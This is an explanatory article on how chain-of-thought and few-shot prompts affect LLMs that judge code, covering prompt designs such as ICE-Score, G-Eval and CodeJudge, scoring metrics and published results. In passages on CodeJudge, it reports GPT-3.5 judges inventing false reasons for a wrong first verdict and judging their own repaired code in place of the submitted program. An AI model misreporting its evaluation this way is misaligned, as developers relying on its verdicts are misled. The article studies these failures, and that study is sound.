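# Chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting for language models that judge code

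## What does a language model do when it judges code?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to give a verdict, a score or a preference on the output of a person or another language model. To judge a program, it receives the source code and a description of the task, then writes a text that ends in a verdict such as "correct", "4 out of 5" or "program B is better". Developers use these verdicts to pick the best of several candidate programs or to filter the training data of coding models, and researchers use them to compare coding models. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, found 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering up to August 2025, none older than 2023. Of these, 27 dealt with generated code.

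Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, write the procedure in one line:

J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

Here p is the programming task, r is the program or programs to be judged, q is the instruction to act as a judge, ⊕ is the layout that joins the three into one prompt, and J is the verdict. In the basic setup, the program never runs. The model may work out what a loop returns for a given input, but it does so by generating text, and nothing outside the model checks the result. Chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting change only the text around the program, not the program or the model.

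### Why judge a program without running it?

People usually check a program's functional correctness, meaning whether it does what its specification says, by running tests. Each test feeds the program an input and compares the output with the expected one. Writing a good test suite takes a lot of labour. The survey by He and colleagues notes that tests are hard to construct at all for some programs, such as those that train AI models or scrape websites. A program can also pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to test.

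Tests also need an environment to run in. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the work this can involve for a single repository (the full store of a project's code): building a Docker image (a packaged system with the right software inside), resolving the dependencies, finding the relevant tests, and writing scripts that run them and read the results. Automated pipelines can do all this for only a limited share of repositories. Many private, corporate or old codebases lack a reproducible environment or a full test suite. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) gives the same motive for judging patches by reading them, which doesn't require a sandbox for each repository.

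A test can show that a function returns the right number, but it can't measure qualities such as whether a colleague will understand the function next year. "Code quality" can mean everything a judge may rate in a program or, more narrowly, its readability, style and maintainability, as opposed to correctness. Panels of human raters traditionally assess quality in the narrow sense, which is slow and expensive. In one poll of software engineering researchers, 84% agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it requires. Automatic similarity scores are cheaper, but they measure how closely a program matches a reference solution, a known correct program for the same task. A correct program can therefore score poorly just because it solves the task differently.

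*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes execution-free checks, which read code instead of running it, as lighter to operate but sometimes less reliable, and sensitive to surface cues such as style when they should judge function. It also says that the signals from tests can be sparse or brittle. Where a good test suite exists, though, researchers generally treat its result as the truth and score the judge against it.

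### Three forms of verdict, two kinds of ground truth

The barest verdict is binary: the program is correct or it is not. A judge can also return a score, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, for correctness or for some quality such as readability. Binary verdicts and scores are both pointwise, because the judge sees one program alone. In pairwise judging it sees two programs for the same task and chooses the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. (Some studies also have a judge rank three or more programs at once.)

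The choice between pointwise scores and pairwise comparisons affects how many judgments are needed and what the verdict means. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten programs make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scores avoid that growth, but they can miss small differences between similar programs, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes. A preference is only relative, so a pairwise judge with no tie option still picks a winner when both programs are wrong. The guessing baseline also differs between the formats. On pairs without ties, random guessing is right half the time.

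Whatever the format, the prompt may include a reference solution for comparison. It may also include a rubric (a written list of criteria), often with a description of each score level.

Evaluating how well a model judges correctness requires known answers, which usually come from tests. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, collected model-written solutions to competition problems and ran each problem's unit tests. They labelled a solution good if it passed every test and bad if it failed any, then paired one good solution with one bad one. Such labels are easy to produce in bulk and do not depend on taste, but tests can miss faults. If a faulty program passes every test, it is labelled good, and a judge that notices the fault is marked wrong.

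For readability and similar qualities, the answer key comes from people. Several raters score each item, and researchers usually reduce their scores to one label, such as the median. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) object to treating that label as the one right answer when the raters disagreed. For example, scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same median as scores of 1, 3 and 5. In the second case, a judge that answers 5 agrees with one rater but misses the median by two points.

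### Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and the program to judge, with no solved example. Curly brackets mark where the actual text goes.

```
Task: {description of the task}
Program: {source code}

Does the program do what the task asks?
Answer with one word: CORRECT or WRONG.
```

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples, called "shots", before the new case. For a code judge, each shot is a program with its verdict.

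```
Judge whether each program does what its task asks.

Task: {example task 1}
Program: {example program 1}
Verdict: WRONG

Task: {example task 2}
Program: {example program 2}
Verdict: CORRECT

Task: {description of the task}
Program: {source code}
Verdict:
```

The model continues the pattern of the examples in the prompt. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change, so the examples affect its output only while they are in the prompt. They can show the format of the answer and perhaps also what separates one verdict from another. Each example adds a whole task and a whole program for the model to process.

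A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt asks for written reasoning before the verdict.

```
Task: {description of the task}
Program: {source code}

Work through what the program does, step by step,
and compare it with what the task asks.
Then end with one line:
Verdict: CORRECT or Verdict: WRONG
```

Only the question and the last line change when the model gives a score or a preference. The sample scoring prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also puts the field for step-by-step analysis above the field for the score.

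Few-shot prompting became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added worked reasoning to such examples in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A few months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got reasoning without any examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step". Zheng and colleagues (2023) coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in a study of chatbot answers, where they tried both a few-shot judge and a chain-of-thought judge.

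Chain-of-thought prompting began as a kind of few-shot prompting in which each example consisted of a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. A judge's prompt can combine the two methods in the same way, by showing example programs with both a written analysis and a verdict. Chain-of-thought prompting without examples needs a way to extract the answer from the reasoning. Kojima and colleagues called the model twice, first to generate the reasoning and then to get the answer from a prompt that included that reasoning and ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". The skeleton above does this in one call by specifying the form of the last line.

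In chain-of-thought prompting, by definition, the reasoning comes before the verdict. A language model writes from left to right, and each new word depends on the words before it, so an analysis written after the verdict cannot change it. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of this order on arithmetic word problems. Models that gave their reasoning after the answer did about as well as with no reasoning. Writing a row of dots instead of reasoning did not improve results either, which suggests that the content of the steps matters and not just the extra length. A prompt that asks for a verdict and then an explanation is therefore not a chain-of-thought prompt, even though the reply may look much the same.

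Jiang and colleagues use the term "thinking model" for a model that produces a long chain of thought in which it can backtrack, check its own work and reconsider. Because it is trained to do this, a thinking model reasons before it answers even when the prompt is the bare zero-shot skeleton, whereas an ordinary model may reply with just the single word it was asked for. An experiment "with and without CoT" therefore compares reasoning with no reasoning on an ordinary model, but on a thinking model it compares reasoning that follows an instruction with reasoning that would have happened anyway.

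### How to score a judge

For a judge that returns binary verdicts, accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. It doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake that have quite different consequences. In a false rejection, the judge calls a correct program wrong, which wastes a programmer's time or throws away a good solution. In a false acceptance, it calls a wrong program correct and lets a bug through. The false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the judge rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. The two rates can differ widely. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test of twelve current models on hardware code in which some rejected more than half of the correct modules, while nearly all accepted few of the buggy ones.

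Accuracy is most misleading when one class is rare. For example, if 90 of 100 programs are wrong and 10 are correct, a judge that answers "wrong" every time, without reading any code, has 90% accuracy but identifies none of the correct programs.

Macro F1 exposes this. It starts from two figures for each class. Precision is the share of the programs which the judge put in the class that really belong there, and recall is the share of the programs belonging to the class that the judge put there. The F1 score combines them:

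F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so the 10 correct programs count as much in total as the 90 wrong ones. For the class "wrong", the lazy judge has a precision of 90/100 and a recall of 90/90, which gives an F1 of 0.95. For the class "correct", its recall is zero, and its F1 is also zero by the usual convention. Its macro F1 is therefore 0.47. Suppose, by contrast, that a second judge reads the code and gets 80% of each class right, that is, 72 of the wrong programs and 8 of the correct ones.

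| Measure | Always answers "wrong" | Right on 80% of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 100% | 20% |
| False acceptance rate | 0% | 20% |
| F1 for "wrong" | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| F1 for "correct" | 0 | 0.44 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The useless judge scores ten points higher on accuracy but lower on macro F1. Even the decent judge has an F1 of only 0.44 for "correct", because correct programs are rare and 18 of the 26 programs it accepts are wrong.

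Evaluating scores on a scale requires other measures. A common one is correlation with human scores, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation uses their ranks. A constant error does not lower the correlation. If people give four programs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, although each of the judge's scores is one point too high.

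Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement itself, and it corrects for the agreement that chance alone would bring. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the raters actually show and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if their ratings had nothing to do with the items. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. In his smallest example two raters mark ten items with 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. That sounds respectable. But 14 of their 20 marks are zeros, and if one shuffled the marks and paired them at random, about 44% of the pairs would clash. The raters clash on 40%, hardly less, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095.

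Rare classes can make raw agreement misleadingly high, just as they do accuracy. Artstein describes a text of about 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belong to the class that two annotators are looking for. If each annotator marked 200 and none of their marks overlapped, they would still agree on 98% of the text. High agreement of this kind does not produce a high alpha. Measured against the true labels in the toy set, alpha is −0.05 for the lazy judge and 0.33 for the judge that reads the code.

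For rating scales, researchers use a form of alpha that penalizes large gaps between scores more than small ones. By a common rule of thumb in the social sciences, data with an alpha of 0.8 or more are reliable, and data between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Human ratings of code can fall far below both thresholds. In 2026, He and colleagues re-analysed readability data in which nine computer science students had rated 124 short pieces of Java code from 1 to 5. The alpha for those ratings was 0.23. A judge that reproduced one student's ratings exactly would still disagree with the other eight much of the time.

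## How is a step-by-step judging prompt built?

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and a candidate program does it in one line of Python:

```
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

The function sorts the numbers from smallest to largest and returns the second-to-last. For [1, 2, 3] it correctly returns 2. For [5, 5, 3] the sorted list is [3, 5, 5], so it returns 5, although the second-largest distinct number is 3. The result is wrong whenever the largest number occurs more than once. `sorted(set(nums))[-2]` fixes this by removing the duplicates first.

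A judge told only to reason step by step can still miss this fault. If it tries only [1, 2, 3], it can reason correctly and still accept the program. Researchers have therefore built prompts with more specific instructions on what to check and different ways of turning the model's text into a score.

### Why the reasoning goes first

Each token of a model's reply (a word or a piece of one) depends on the text before it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, a study of LLM judges on software engineering tasks, write its probability as

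p(outₖ | in, out₍﹤ₖ₎)

where "in" is the prompt, outₖ is the k-th token of the reply, and out₍﹤ₖ₎ is everything the model has written before it.

If the reply starts with the verdict, the model has written nothing before it. It has to sort the list, pick the element and compare it with the requirement, all within the computation that produces a single token. A judge that reasons first can spread out the work:

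```
sorted([5, 5, 3]) gives [3, 5, 5].
The element at position -2 is 5.
The distinct numbers are 5 and 3, so the answer should be 3.
5 is not 3.
Verdict: WRONG
```

Each line is easy for the model to write given the lines above it, and at the end it only has to restate a mismatch that is already in the text. A mistake in one line also carries into the lines after it. If the first line had given [3, 5], as though sorting removed duplicates, position -2 would hold 3 and the remaining steps would lead to a verdict of CORRECT.

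Asking a model to explain its verdict can affect the verdict even when the explanation comes afterwards, because the request is already in the prompt. Chiang and Lee (2023) observed this effect in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, where ChatGPT rated summaries and dialogue replies. For the coherence of summaries, its ratings had a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.34 when it could output only a number, 0.56 when it had to rate first and then explain, and 0.64 when it had to analyse first and then rate. For relevance, rating first did better than analysing first, with 0.51 against 0.44. Chiang and Lee suspect that a model that has to explain its ratings tends to give ones that are easy to explain, and that these are closer to human ratings.

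In Wei and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, by contrast, reasoning after the answer brought no gain. One plausible reason is that arithmetic depends on intermediate results, which judging coherence mostly doesn't. Working out what a function returns for [5, 5, 3] is more like arithmetic because it also depends on intermediate results.

Asking for the verdict on the last line does not guarantee that the reasoning comes before it. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, give an example in which GPT-3.5 judges a correct function that returns the greatest number that occurs in a list at least as often as its own value. The reply opened with the conclusion that the code did not cover all the required functionalities. The reasoning came afterwards and justified this conclusion with the false claim that the code did not consider how often a number occurs.

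### ICE-Score: criteria and a scale

ICE-Score asks for a score from 0 to 4. Zhuo (2023), in *ICE-Score*, assembled the prompt from a task instruction, a set of criteria and three fixed evaluation steps, and used it mainly with GPT-3.5. Shortened and reworded, the version for functional correctness looks like this:

```
Rate the code on one metric only.

Functional Correctness (0-4)
Assess the logic line by line. Ignore the length of the code.
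0: fails all possible tests
4: passes all possible tests

A step-by-step judging prompt can instruct the model to read the problem and identify the required functionalities, then compare the code with the problem and the criteria, and finally assign a score from 0 to 4.

Problem: {description of the task}
Code: {source code}
```

Only the lowest and highest scores on this scale have descriptions. The function for finding the second-largest value passes many possible tests and fails others, so the judge must choose between 1, 2 and 3 without guidance. Zhuo's separate scale for usefulness describes all five levels, in line with the scale developers had used to grade similar code. A 3 for usefulness means the code is helpful but needs a slight change, which fits a function that lacks only a call to `set`.

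In the basic version the model replies with a score. The three steps are instructions, and nothing in the reply shows whether the model followed them. The chain-of-thought variant adds the line "Step-by-step Evaluation:" at the end of the prompt, and the model continues from there. For the second-largest function it might write:

```
The task asks for the second-largest distinct number, so repeated
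values should count once. The code sorts the list and returns the
element before the last. It does not remove duplicates. For
[5, 5, 3] it returns 5, but the answer should be 3. When the largest
number occurs only once, the result is right.
Functional Correctness: 3
```

The score then has to be extracted from a paragraph of text. Kojima and colleagues called the model a second time to do this. Zhuo instead used a rule-based parser, a short program that finds the score by fixed rules. These rules need care because text about code often contains other digits. A parser that took the first digit of this reply would return 5, which isn't on the scale. For most of their judges, Wang and colleagues searched for patterns such as "Overall: X" or a number in double square brackets, and recorded −1 if they found no valid score. A judge that reasoned well but formatted its last line incorrectly therefore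 received a worse mark than one that misjudged the program.

A scale also needs a cut-off to give a verdict on correctness. When Tong and Zhang compared ICE-Score with binary judges, they counted a 4 as "correct" and any lower score as "incorrect". With that cut-off, a 3 correctly rejects the second-largest function, but it would also reject a working program that the judge scored 3 because of a minor doubt.

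### G-Eval: steps written once, scores averaged

ICE-Score is a simplified version of G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues designed for judging summaries and dialogue (*G-EVAL*, 2023). A G-Eval prompt also starts with a task description and a criterion, but the researchers then add the line "Evaluation Steps:" and the model writes the steps itself. For the coherence of news summaries, GPT-4's prompt had three steps: identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5.

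Liu and colleagues call this list a chain of thought. The model writes it from the task description and the criterion alone, however, before it has seen anything to judge, and the same list then goes into the prompt for every item. Applied to code, that means one list for a whole kind of judging, such as rating Python functions for correctness. The model does not write a new one for each program. The list might read:

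```
1. Read the problem and note the required output and any conditions.
2. Check whether the program meets them for usual and unusual inputs.
3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.
```

These steps can't mention duplicates, because the model wrote them without seeing the problem, which asks for the second-largest distinct number. The prompt ends with a form that allows only a score, so the judge's whole reply is a digit, such as 3. If the model works out the function's result for [5, 5, 3] at all, it does so without writing anything down. In one published prompt, for rating how engaging a dialogue reply is, the last evaluation step calls for a brief explanation, but the form below it accepts only scores.

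The steps may therefore contribute little reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that, with GPT-4, removing the steps lowered the average Spearman correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.514 to 0.500. Chiang and Lee found no consistent benefit with ChatGPT and note that the generated steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

G-Eval's other component is its scoring rule. Liu and colleagues had noticed that on a scale from 1 to 5 a judge often gives nearly everything the same digit, such as 3, and that it sticks to whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many items then tie. Their remedy is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to all the possible scores:

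score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is each score on the scale and p(sᵢ) is its probability. The result is the expected score, the average the judge would give over very many tries.

GPT-4 did not make its token probabilities available at the time, so the researchers estimated them from 20 replies to the same prompt. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 1. At a temperature of 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and 20 replies would normally be identical. Suppose that the 20 replies on the second-largest function consist of three 2s, nine 3s and eight 4s. The score is then

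0.15 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 = 3.25

A single reply at temperature 0 would probably be 3. It would also be 3 for a program that received eight 2s, nine 3s and three 4s, whose expected score is 2.75. Zhuo used a temperature of 0 and one score per program to reduce cost, and so lost the finer distinctions that expected scores provide.

When the probabilities are available, a short calculation replaces the repeated calls. The model usually gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores, so the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* first divides the probability of each score by the total for all five. The rule also works without the evaluation steps. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to a judge that rates chatbot replies from 0 to 100, where a probability of 60% for 30 and 40% for 40 gives a score of 34.

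Averaging accounts for the judge's uncertainty, but it doesn't check the program any further. If the model overlooks the word "distinct" in all 20 replies, the function still gets a 5.

Wang and colleagues used G-Eval to judge code with GPT-4o, which also generated the steps. They drew 20 replies at a temperature of 1, each at most 20 tokens long and with the score first, then averaged the scores, discarding replies without one. For pairwise judging, they counted a vote for one program as 1, a vote for the other as −1 and a tie as 0. They declared a draw if the average lay between −0.7 and 0.7, so a vote of 16 to 4, which averages 0.6, counted as a draw. They chose this threshold so that about a third of the pairs would end in a draw.

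### CodeJudge: analysis in one call, verdict in another

Tong and Zhang wanted the model to examine each program before scoring it. They show why with a function that should sort the letters within each word of a sentence. One candidate lacked only the step that joins the sorted letters back into a word. Another consisted only of `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. Without a reference solution, ICE-Score gave both a 2.

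CodeJudge's mode for binary verdicts uses two prompts. The first contains the problem and the code, and here too a shortened version shows the idea:

```
Check whether the code covers the required functionalities.
Do not provide a corrected version.

1. Read the problem and identify what the code has to do.
2. Read the code and analyse its logic.
3. Conclude your evaluation.
```

The model is free to answer at any length and in any form. About the second-largest function it might write:

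```
The function should return the second-largest distinct value. The
code sorts the list and returns the element before the last, but it
keeps duplicates. For [5, 5, 3] it returns 5 instead of 3. The code
does not cover the requirement that the values be distinct.
```

A second call passes this text back to the model with the instruction to output "Yes" if the analysis finds the code correct and "No" otherwise. Here the reply would be "No", which a simple parser converts to 0. Tong and Zhang found that the parser could handle every reply to the second prompt. Because the calls are separate, the model can write its analysis without following an answer format, and the second call only has to reduce that analysis to "Yes" or "No".

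The ban on corrected versions addresses a failure that Tong and Zhang observed when they tried a plain chain-of-thought prompt with GPT-3.5. The model sometimes found the errors, repaired the code and then judged its own repair. In one case, where the candidate was again only `pass`, the model noted that the code was incomplete, wrote a full solution, and concluded that "this code snippet" covered the required functionalities. A model judging the second-largest function could make the same mistake by writing `sorted(set(nums))[-2]`, observing that it returns 3 for [5, 5, 3], and answering "correct".

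Tong and Zhang describe the second call as a double-check of the analysis, but its prompt contains neither the problem nor the code. At most, the model can notice that the analysis contradicts itself. If the analysis states that `sorted` removes duplicates, the second call has no way to find out that this is false. The researchers also manually reviewed 600 wrong verdicts, many of them on competition problems. In 53% the model had misread the code's logic, and in another 26% it had misidentified what the task required. Both kinds of mistake arise in the first call.

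For graded scores, CodeJudge has a separate mode in which the model lists the program's faults. The prompt includes a catalogue of common faults with a fixed severity for each, and a formula outside the model deducts points:

| Severity | Faults in the catalogue | Points deducted |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Missing imports, no error messages for unexpected input, inefficient code | 0 |
| Small | Edge case not handled | 5 |
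| Major | Logic error | 50 |
| Fatal | Undefined function or variable, unfinished code | 100 |

score = 1 − min(100, total points deducted) / 100

The reply consists only of a list in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. For the second-largest function it could be:

```
[{"inconsistency": "Edge case not handled", "severity": "Small"}]
```

That gives a score of 0.95. But the judge could just as reasonably call the fault a logic error, since the code ignores a condition explicitly stated in the task, and then the score is 0.50. If the judge lists the fault under both headings, the score is 0.45. The fault is the same in all three cases, and the scores differ only because of how the judge labels it.

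Tong and Zhang tried several settings for the deductions on 32 programming tasks and kept the one that correlated best with the known answers. They meant the score to show how far a program is from what the user wanted, and 0.95 is a fair description for a developer who can add `set` in a few seconds. The score would be misleading as a measure of correctness, because the function fails any test suite that includes [5, 5, 3]. The fault list is also quicker to produce than a free analysis. With GPT-3.5 and a reference solution, it took 1.1 seconds per program on average, while the two-call mode took 2.4.

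### Solving the task before judging the answer

These judges all start from the candidate's code, but a judge can instead solve the task itself and then compare the candidate's code with its own solution. Zheng and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt for mathematics and reasoning questions gives the judge a question and two answers, and tells it to solve the question independently, step by step, before comparing the answers with its own. *PopAlign* (2024) uses a similar prompt for comparing chatbot replies, which requires the judge to write its own answer before judging any other.

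A step-by-step judging prompt is meant to stop the candidate's answer from misleading the judge. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge two answers to a question about the total price of some books. The correct total was $280, and the answers given were $115 and $295. With the ordinary judging prompt, GPT-4 first declared $295 correct. It then worked out the three subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question alone, it got $280.

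Telling the judge to solve the problem first did not fully remove this influence, because the candidate answers were still in the prompt while the model worked out its own. Zheng and colleagues found that in many cases the model's solution contained exactly the same mistake as the answers it was judging. A code judge could fall into this by writing its own version of the second-largest function as

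```
sorted(nums, reverse=True)[1]
```

This sorts from largest to smallest and takes the second element. It looks different from the candidate's line but has the same fault. Both return 5 for [5, 5, 3], so when the judge compares them, it finds that they agree and accepts the program.

The remedy was to split the work into two calls. In the first, the model sees only the question and writes a solution. The second prompt includes this solution as a reference, alongside the answers to be judged. GPT-4 was tested on pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair judged in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when it solved the problem within the same call, and in 3 with the separate reference.

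For the second-largest function, the first call might produce `sorted(set(nums))[-2]`. In the second, the judge could write:

```
The reference removes duplicates before sorting. The candidate does
not. For [1, 2, 3] both return 2. For [5, 5, 3] the reference
returns 3 and the candidate returns 5.
Verdict: WRONG
```

The difference between the two lines of code leads the judge to a revealing input, which the general instruction to reason step by step did not. But a correct candidate can also look quite unlike the reference, for instance if it finds the same number with a loop. Tong and Zhang suspect that their judges put too much weight on such differences. GPT-3.5's scores for a set of short Python snippets agreed less well with developers' usefulness ratings when the prompt included a human-written reference.

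The judge's own reference solution can also be wrong. If the model misses the word "distinct" when solving the task, the second call compares the faulty candidate with a faulty reference, and a correct candidate may look wrong. Tong and Zhang found that human-written reference solutions helped more on difficult programming tasks than on simple ones. A judge's own solution is also least likely to be right on difficult tasks.

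## How much does asking for reasoning improve the verdict?

Asking for written reasoning before the verdict usually makes a code judge slightly more accurate if the model does not reason by default. The gains range from almost nothing to 17 percentage points, with the largest coming from a prompt built around a written analysis. Some prompts that asked for even more reasoning lowered accuracy.

Most of the controlled comparisons date from 2023 to early 2025 and used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo. Their figures are out of date as a guide to how accurate judges are now. They are still useful because those models answered without reasoning when the prompt didn't ask for any, so researchers could cleanly compare verdicts with and without it.

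### Agreement with human ratings

One of the earliest tests on code is the 2023 comparison by Zhuo of ICE-Score's basic version with its chain-of-thought variant. GPT-3.5 rated short Python snippets from CoNaLa, a set of 472 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow. Five code generators had answered each task, and experienced developers had graded the answers for usefulness from 0 to 4, with about 4.5 graders per snippet. (Zhuo gives the total as 2,860 snippets, but five for each of 472 tasks makes 2,360.)

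Zhuo calculated the correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades at two levels. The example-level figure is the average of the correlations within each task. The corpus-level figure is a single correlation across the snippets from all tasks. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose three snippets for one task get grades of 0, 1 and 2 from people and scores of 2, 3 and 4 from the judge. Three snippets for another task get grades of 2, 3 and 4 and scores of 0, 1 and 2. Within each task, the judge's scores rise in step with the human grades, so the example-level correlation is 1. Across all six snippets, the Pearson correlation is −0.2, because the judge gives higher scores to the first task's snippets, while people give higher grades to the second's.

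These are the results without a reference solution. The only new measure is Kendall's tau, which compares the number of snippet pairs that the judge and the people ranked in the same order with the number they ranked in opposite orders.

| Correlation with human grades | GPT-3.5, score only | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-4, score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example level, Kendall | 0.556 | 0.561 | 0.612 |
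| Example level, Pearson | 0.613 | 0.628 | 0.658 |
| Example level, Spearman | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.611 |
| Corpus level, Kendall | 0.546 | 0.579 | 0.592 |
| Corpus level, Pearson | 0.649 | 0.703 | 0.720 |
| Corpus level, Spearman | 0.635 | 0.665 | 0.688 |

Chain of thought raised all six correlations, but two of the example-level ones rose by less than 0.01. The corpus-level Pearson correlation rose the most, from 0.649 to 0.703. Reasoning therefore seems mainly to have made scores more comparable across tasks. It did little to help GPT-3.5 rank competing answers to the same task, which a developer choosing among candidates needs.

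The pattern was similar when the prompt included a reference solution. The corpus-level Pearson correlation rose from 0.661 to 0.712, and the example-level correlations rose by 0.016 to 0.022.

Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without chain of thought helped more on every measure than adding chain of thought to GPT-3.5, with or without a reference. Zhuo did not report GPT-4 with chain of thought, so it is unclear whether the stronger model would have gained from it too. The paper calls the improvement from chain of thought significant but gives no margins of error. Because of limited resources, Zhuo tested chain of thought only on the usefulness grades, not on the paper's other data, where tests decide whether a program is correct.

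In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues took 50 tasks each in translating code between programming languages, generating functions and summarising code. Three of twelve code models responded to each task, giving 450 responses. Two people scored every response from 1 to 5, and the average of their scores was the label. The raters agreed well, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 for translation and 0.80 for generation. The table shows each method's Pearson correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100.

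| Method | Translation | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 79.11 | 57.02 |
| GPT-4o, G-Eval | 77.14 | 63.05 |
| GPT-4o, BatchEval | 81.32 | 63.04 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, plain prompt | 70.27 | 68.51 |
| Best text-similarity metric | 34.23 | 65.55 |

In the G-Eval row, GPT-4o scored each program without first writing any reasoning about it. Its slightly worse result on translation and better result on generation therefore don't show the effect of such reasoning.

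The plain prompt produced more reasoning. It made the judge score two aspects of each response, such as readability and consistency with the source, before giving an overall score. In one published example, a C program used its own formula to generate pseudo-random numbers from a fixed seed, while the Python translation called the standard library without setting the seed. GPT-4o pointed out under both aspects that the translation did not reproduce the original algorithm, then gave an overall score of 3, compared with the human score of 3.25.

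BatchEval does not isolate the effect of reasoning either. It scores ten responses together in one prompt and repeats this over five rounds, choosing batches that contain a spread of scores. Any gain could come from putting the responses side by side or from scoring them repeatedly.

The differences between GPT-4o's three methods are also small for a sample of this size. With 150 responses per task type, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.57 runs from about 0.45 to 0.67. Comparing methods on the same responses is more precise than that interval suggests, but a gap of 0.02 on translation is still weak evidence that one method is better. Wang and colleagues call the improvement from such strategies marginal. The choice of model mattered more. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-V2.5 was 9 points behind GPT-4o on translation and 11 points ahead on generation.

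On generation, a simple text-similarity metric that compares the response with a reference solution also did better than all three GPT-4o methods, which had no reference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which mostly required calling the right project functions with the right arguments, so the wording of a correct answer was fairly predictable.

The gains were larger when GPT-4o had to choose between two responses or declare a tie. On translation, it matched the human preference for 57.3% of pairs with the plain prompt, 64.7% with G-Eval and 65.3% with BatchEval. Guessing would match 33.3%. Part of G-Eval's lead over the plain prompt may come from its threshold for ties, which produced about as many ties as the human labels contained. The plain judge had no such threshold.

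### Agreement with tests

Reasoning might help more with judging whether a program is correct than with rating its usefulness, because judging correctness depends more on intermediate results. Tong and Zhang tested this in 2024 with GPT-3.5-Turbo on HumanEval-X, a set of 164 introductory programming tasks in several languages, with tests for each. They varied the prompt and measured the percentage of the judge's verdicts that matched the test results.

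| Prompt | With a reference solution | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.96 | 65.15 |
| Chain of thought only | 77.65 | 68.56 |
| Chain of thought and three examples | 78.22 | 67.61 |
| CodeJudge | 81.63 | 74.43 |
| CodeJudge and chain of thought | 78.60 | 72.16 |
| CodeJudge and three examples | 77.84 | 69.89 |
| CodeJudge, chain of thought and three examples | 77.27 | 69.51 |

The plain-prompt figures come from a separate comparison in the same paper, where CodeJudge scored 80.56% with a reference and 73.13% without. The two comparisons appear to use different samples, since all the percentages in the other rows correspond to whole numbers of programs out of 528, while those in the separate comparison correspond to 396 programs per language.

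Chain of thought alone scores 1.7 points higher than the plain prompt with a reference and 3.4 points higher without one. But CodeJudge's accuracy differs by more than a point between the two samples of programs, so perhaps a third or more of those gains is due to the choice of programs. A generic instruction to think step by step helped GPT-3.5 by a point or two at most with a reference, and perhaps slightly more without one.

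CodeJudge helped more, beating the plain prompt on the same programs by 4.6 points with a reference and by 8.0 without. CodeJudge is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, but its prompt also contains specific instructions, such as the ban on corrected versions, so the gain can't be credited to reasoning alone.

"CodeJudge and chain of thought" adds a second request for step-by-step reasoning to a prompt that already produces an analysis. With a reference, accuracy fell from 81.63% to 78.60%, or from 431 correct verdicts to 415. This drop is therefore not evidence that a judge should skip the reasoning.

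Tong and Zhang attribute the drop to two failures they had seen with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model invents evidence for a wrong first conclusion or judges its own repair instead of the original code. They give one example of each but don't report how often either occurred, so it is uncertain how much of the drop they caused.

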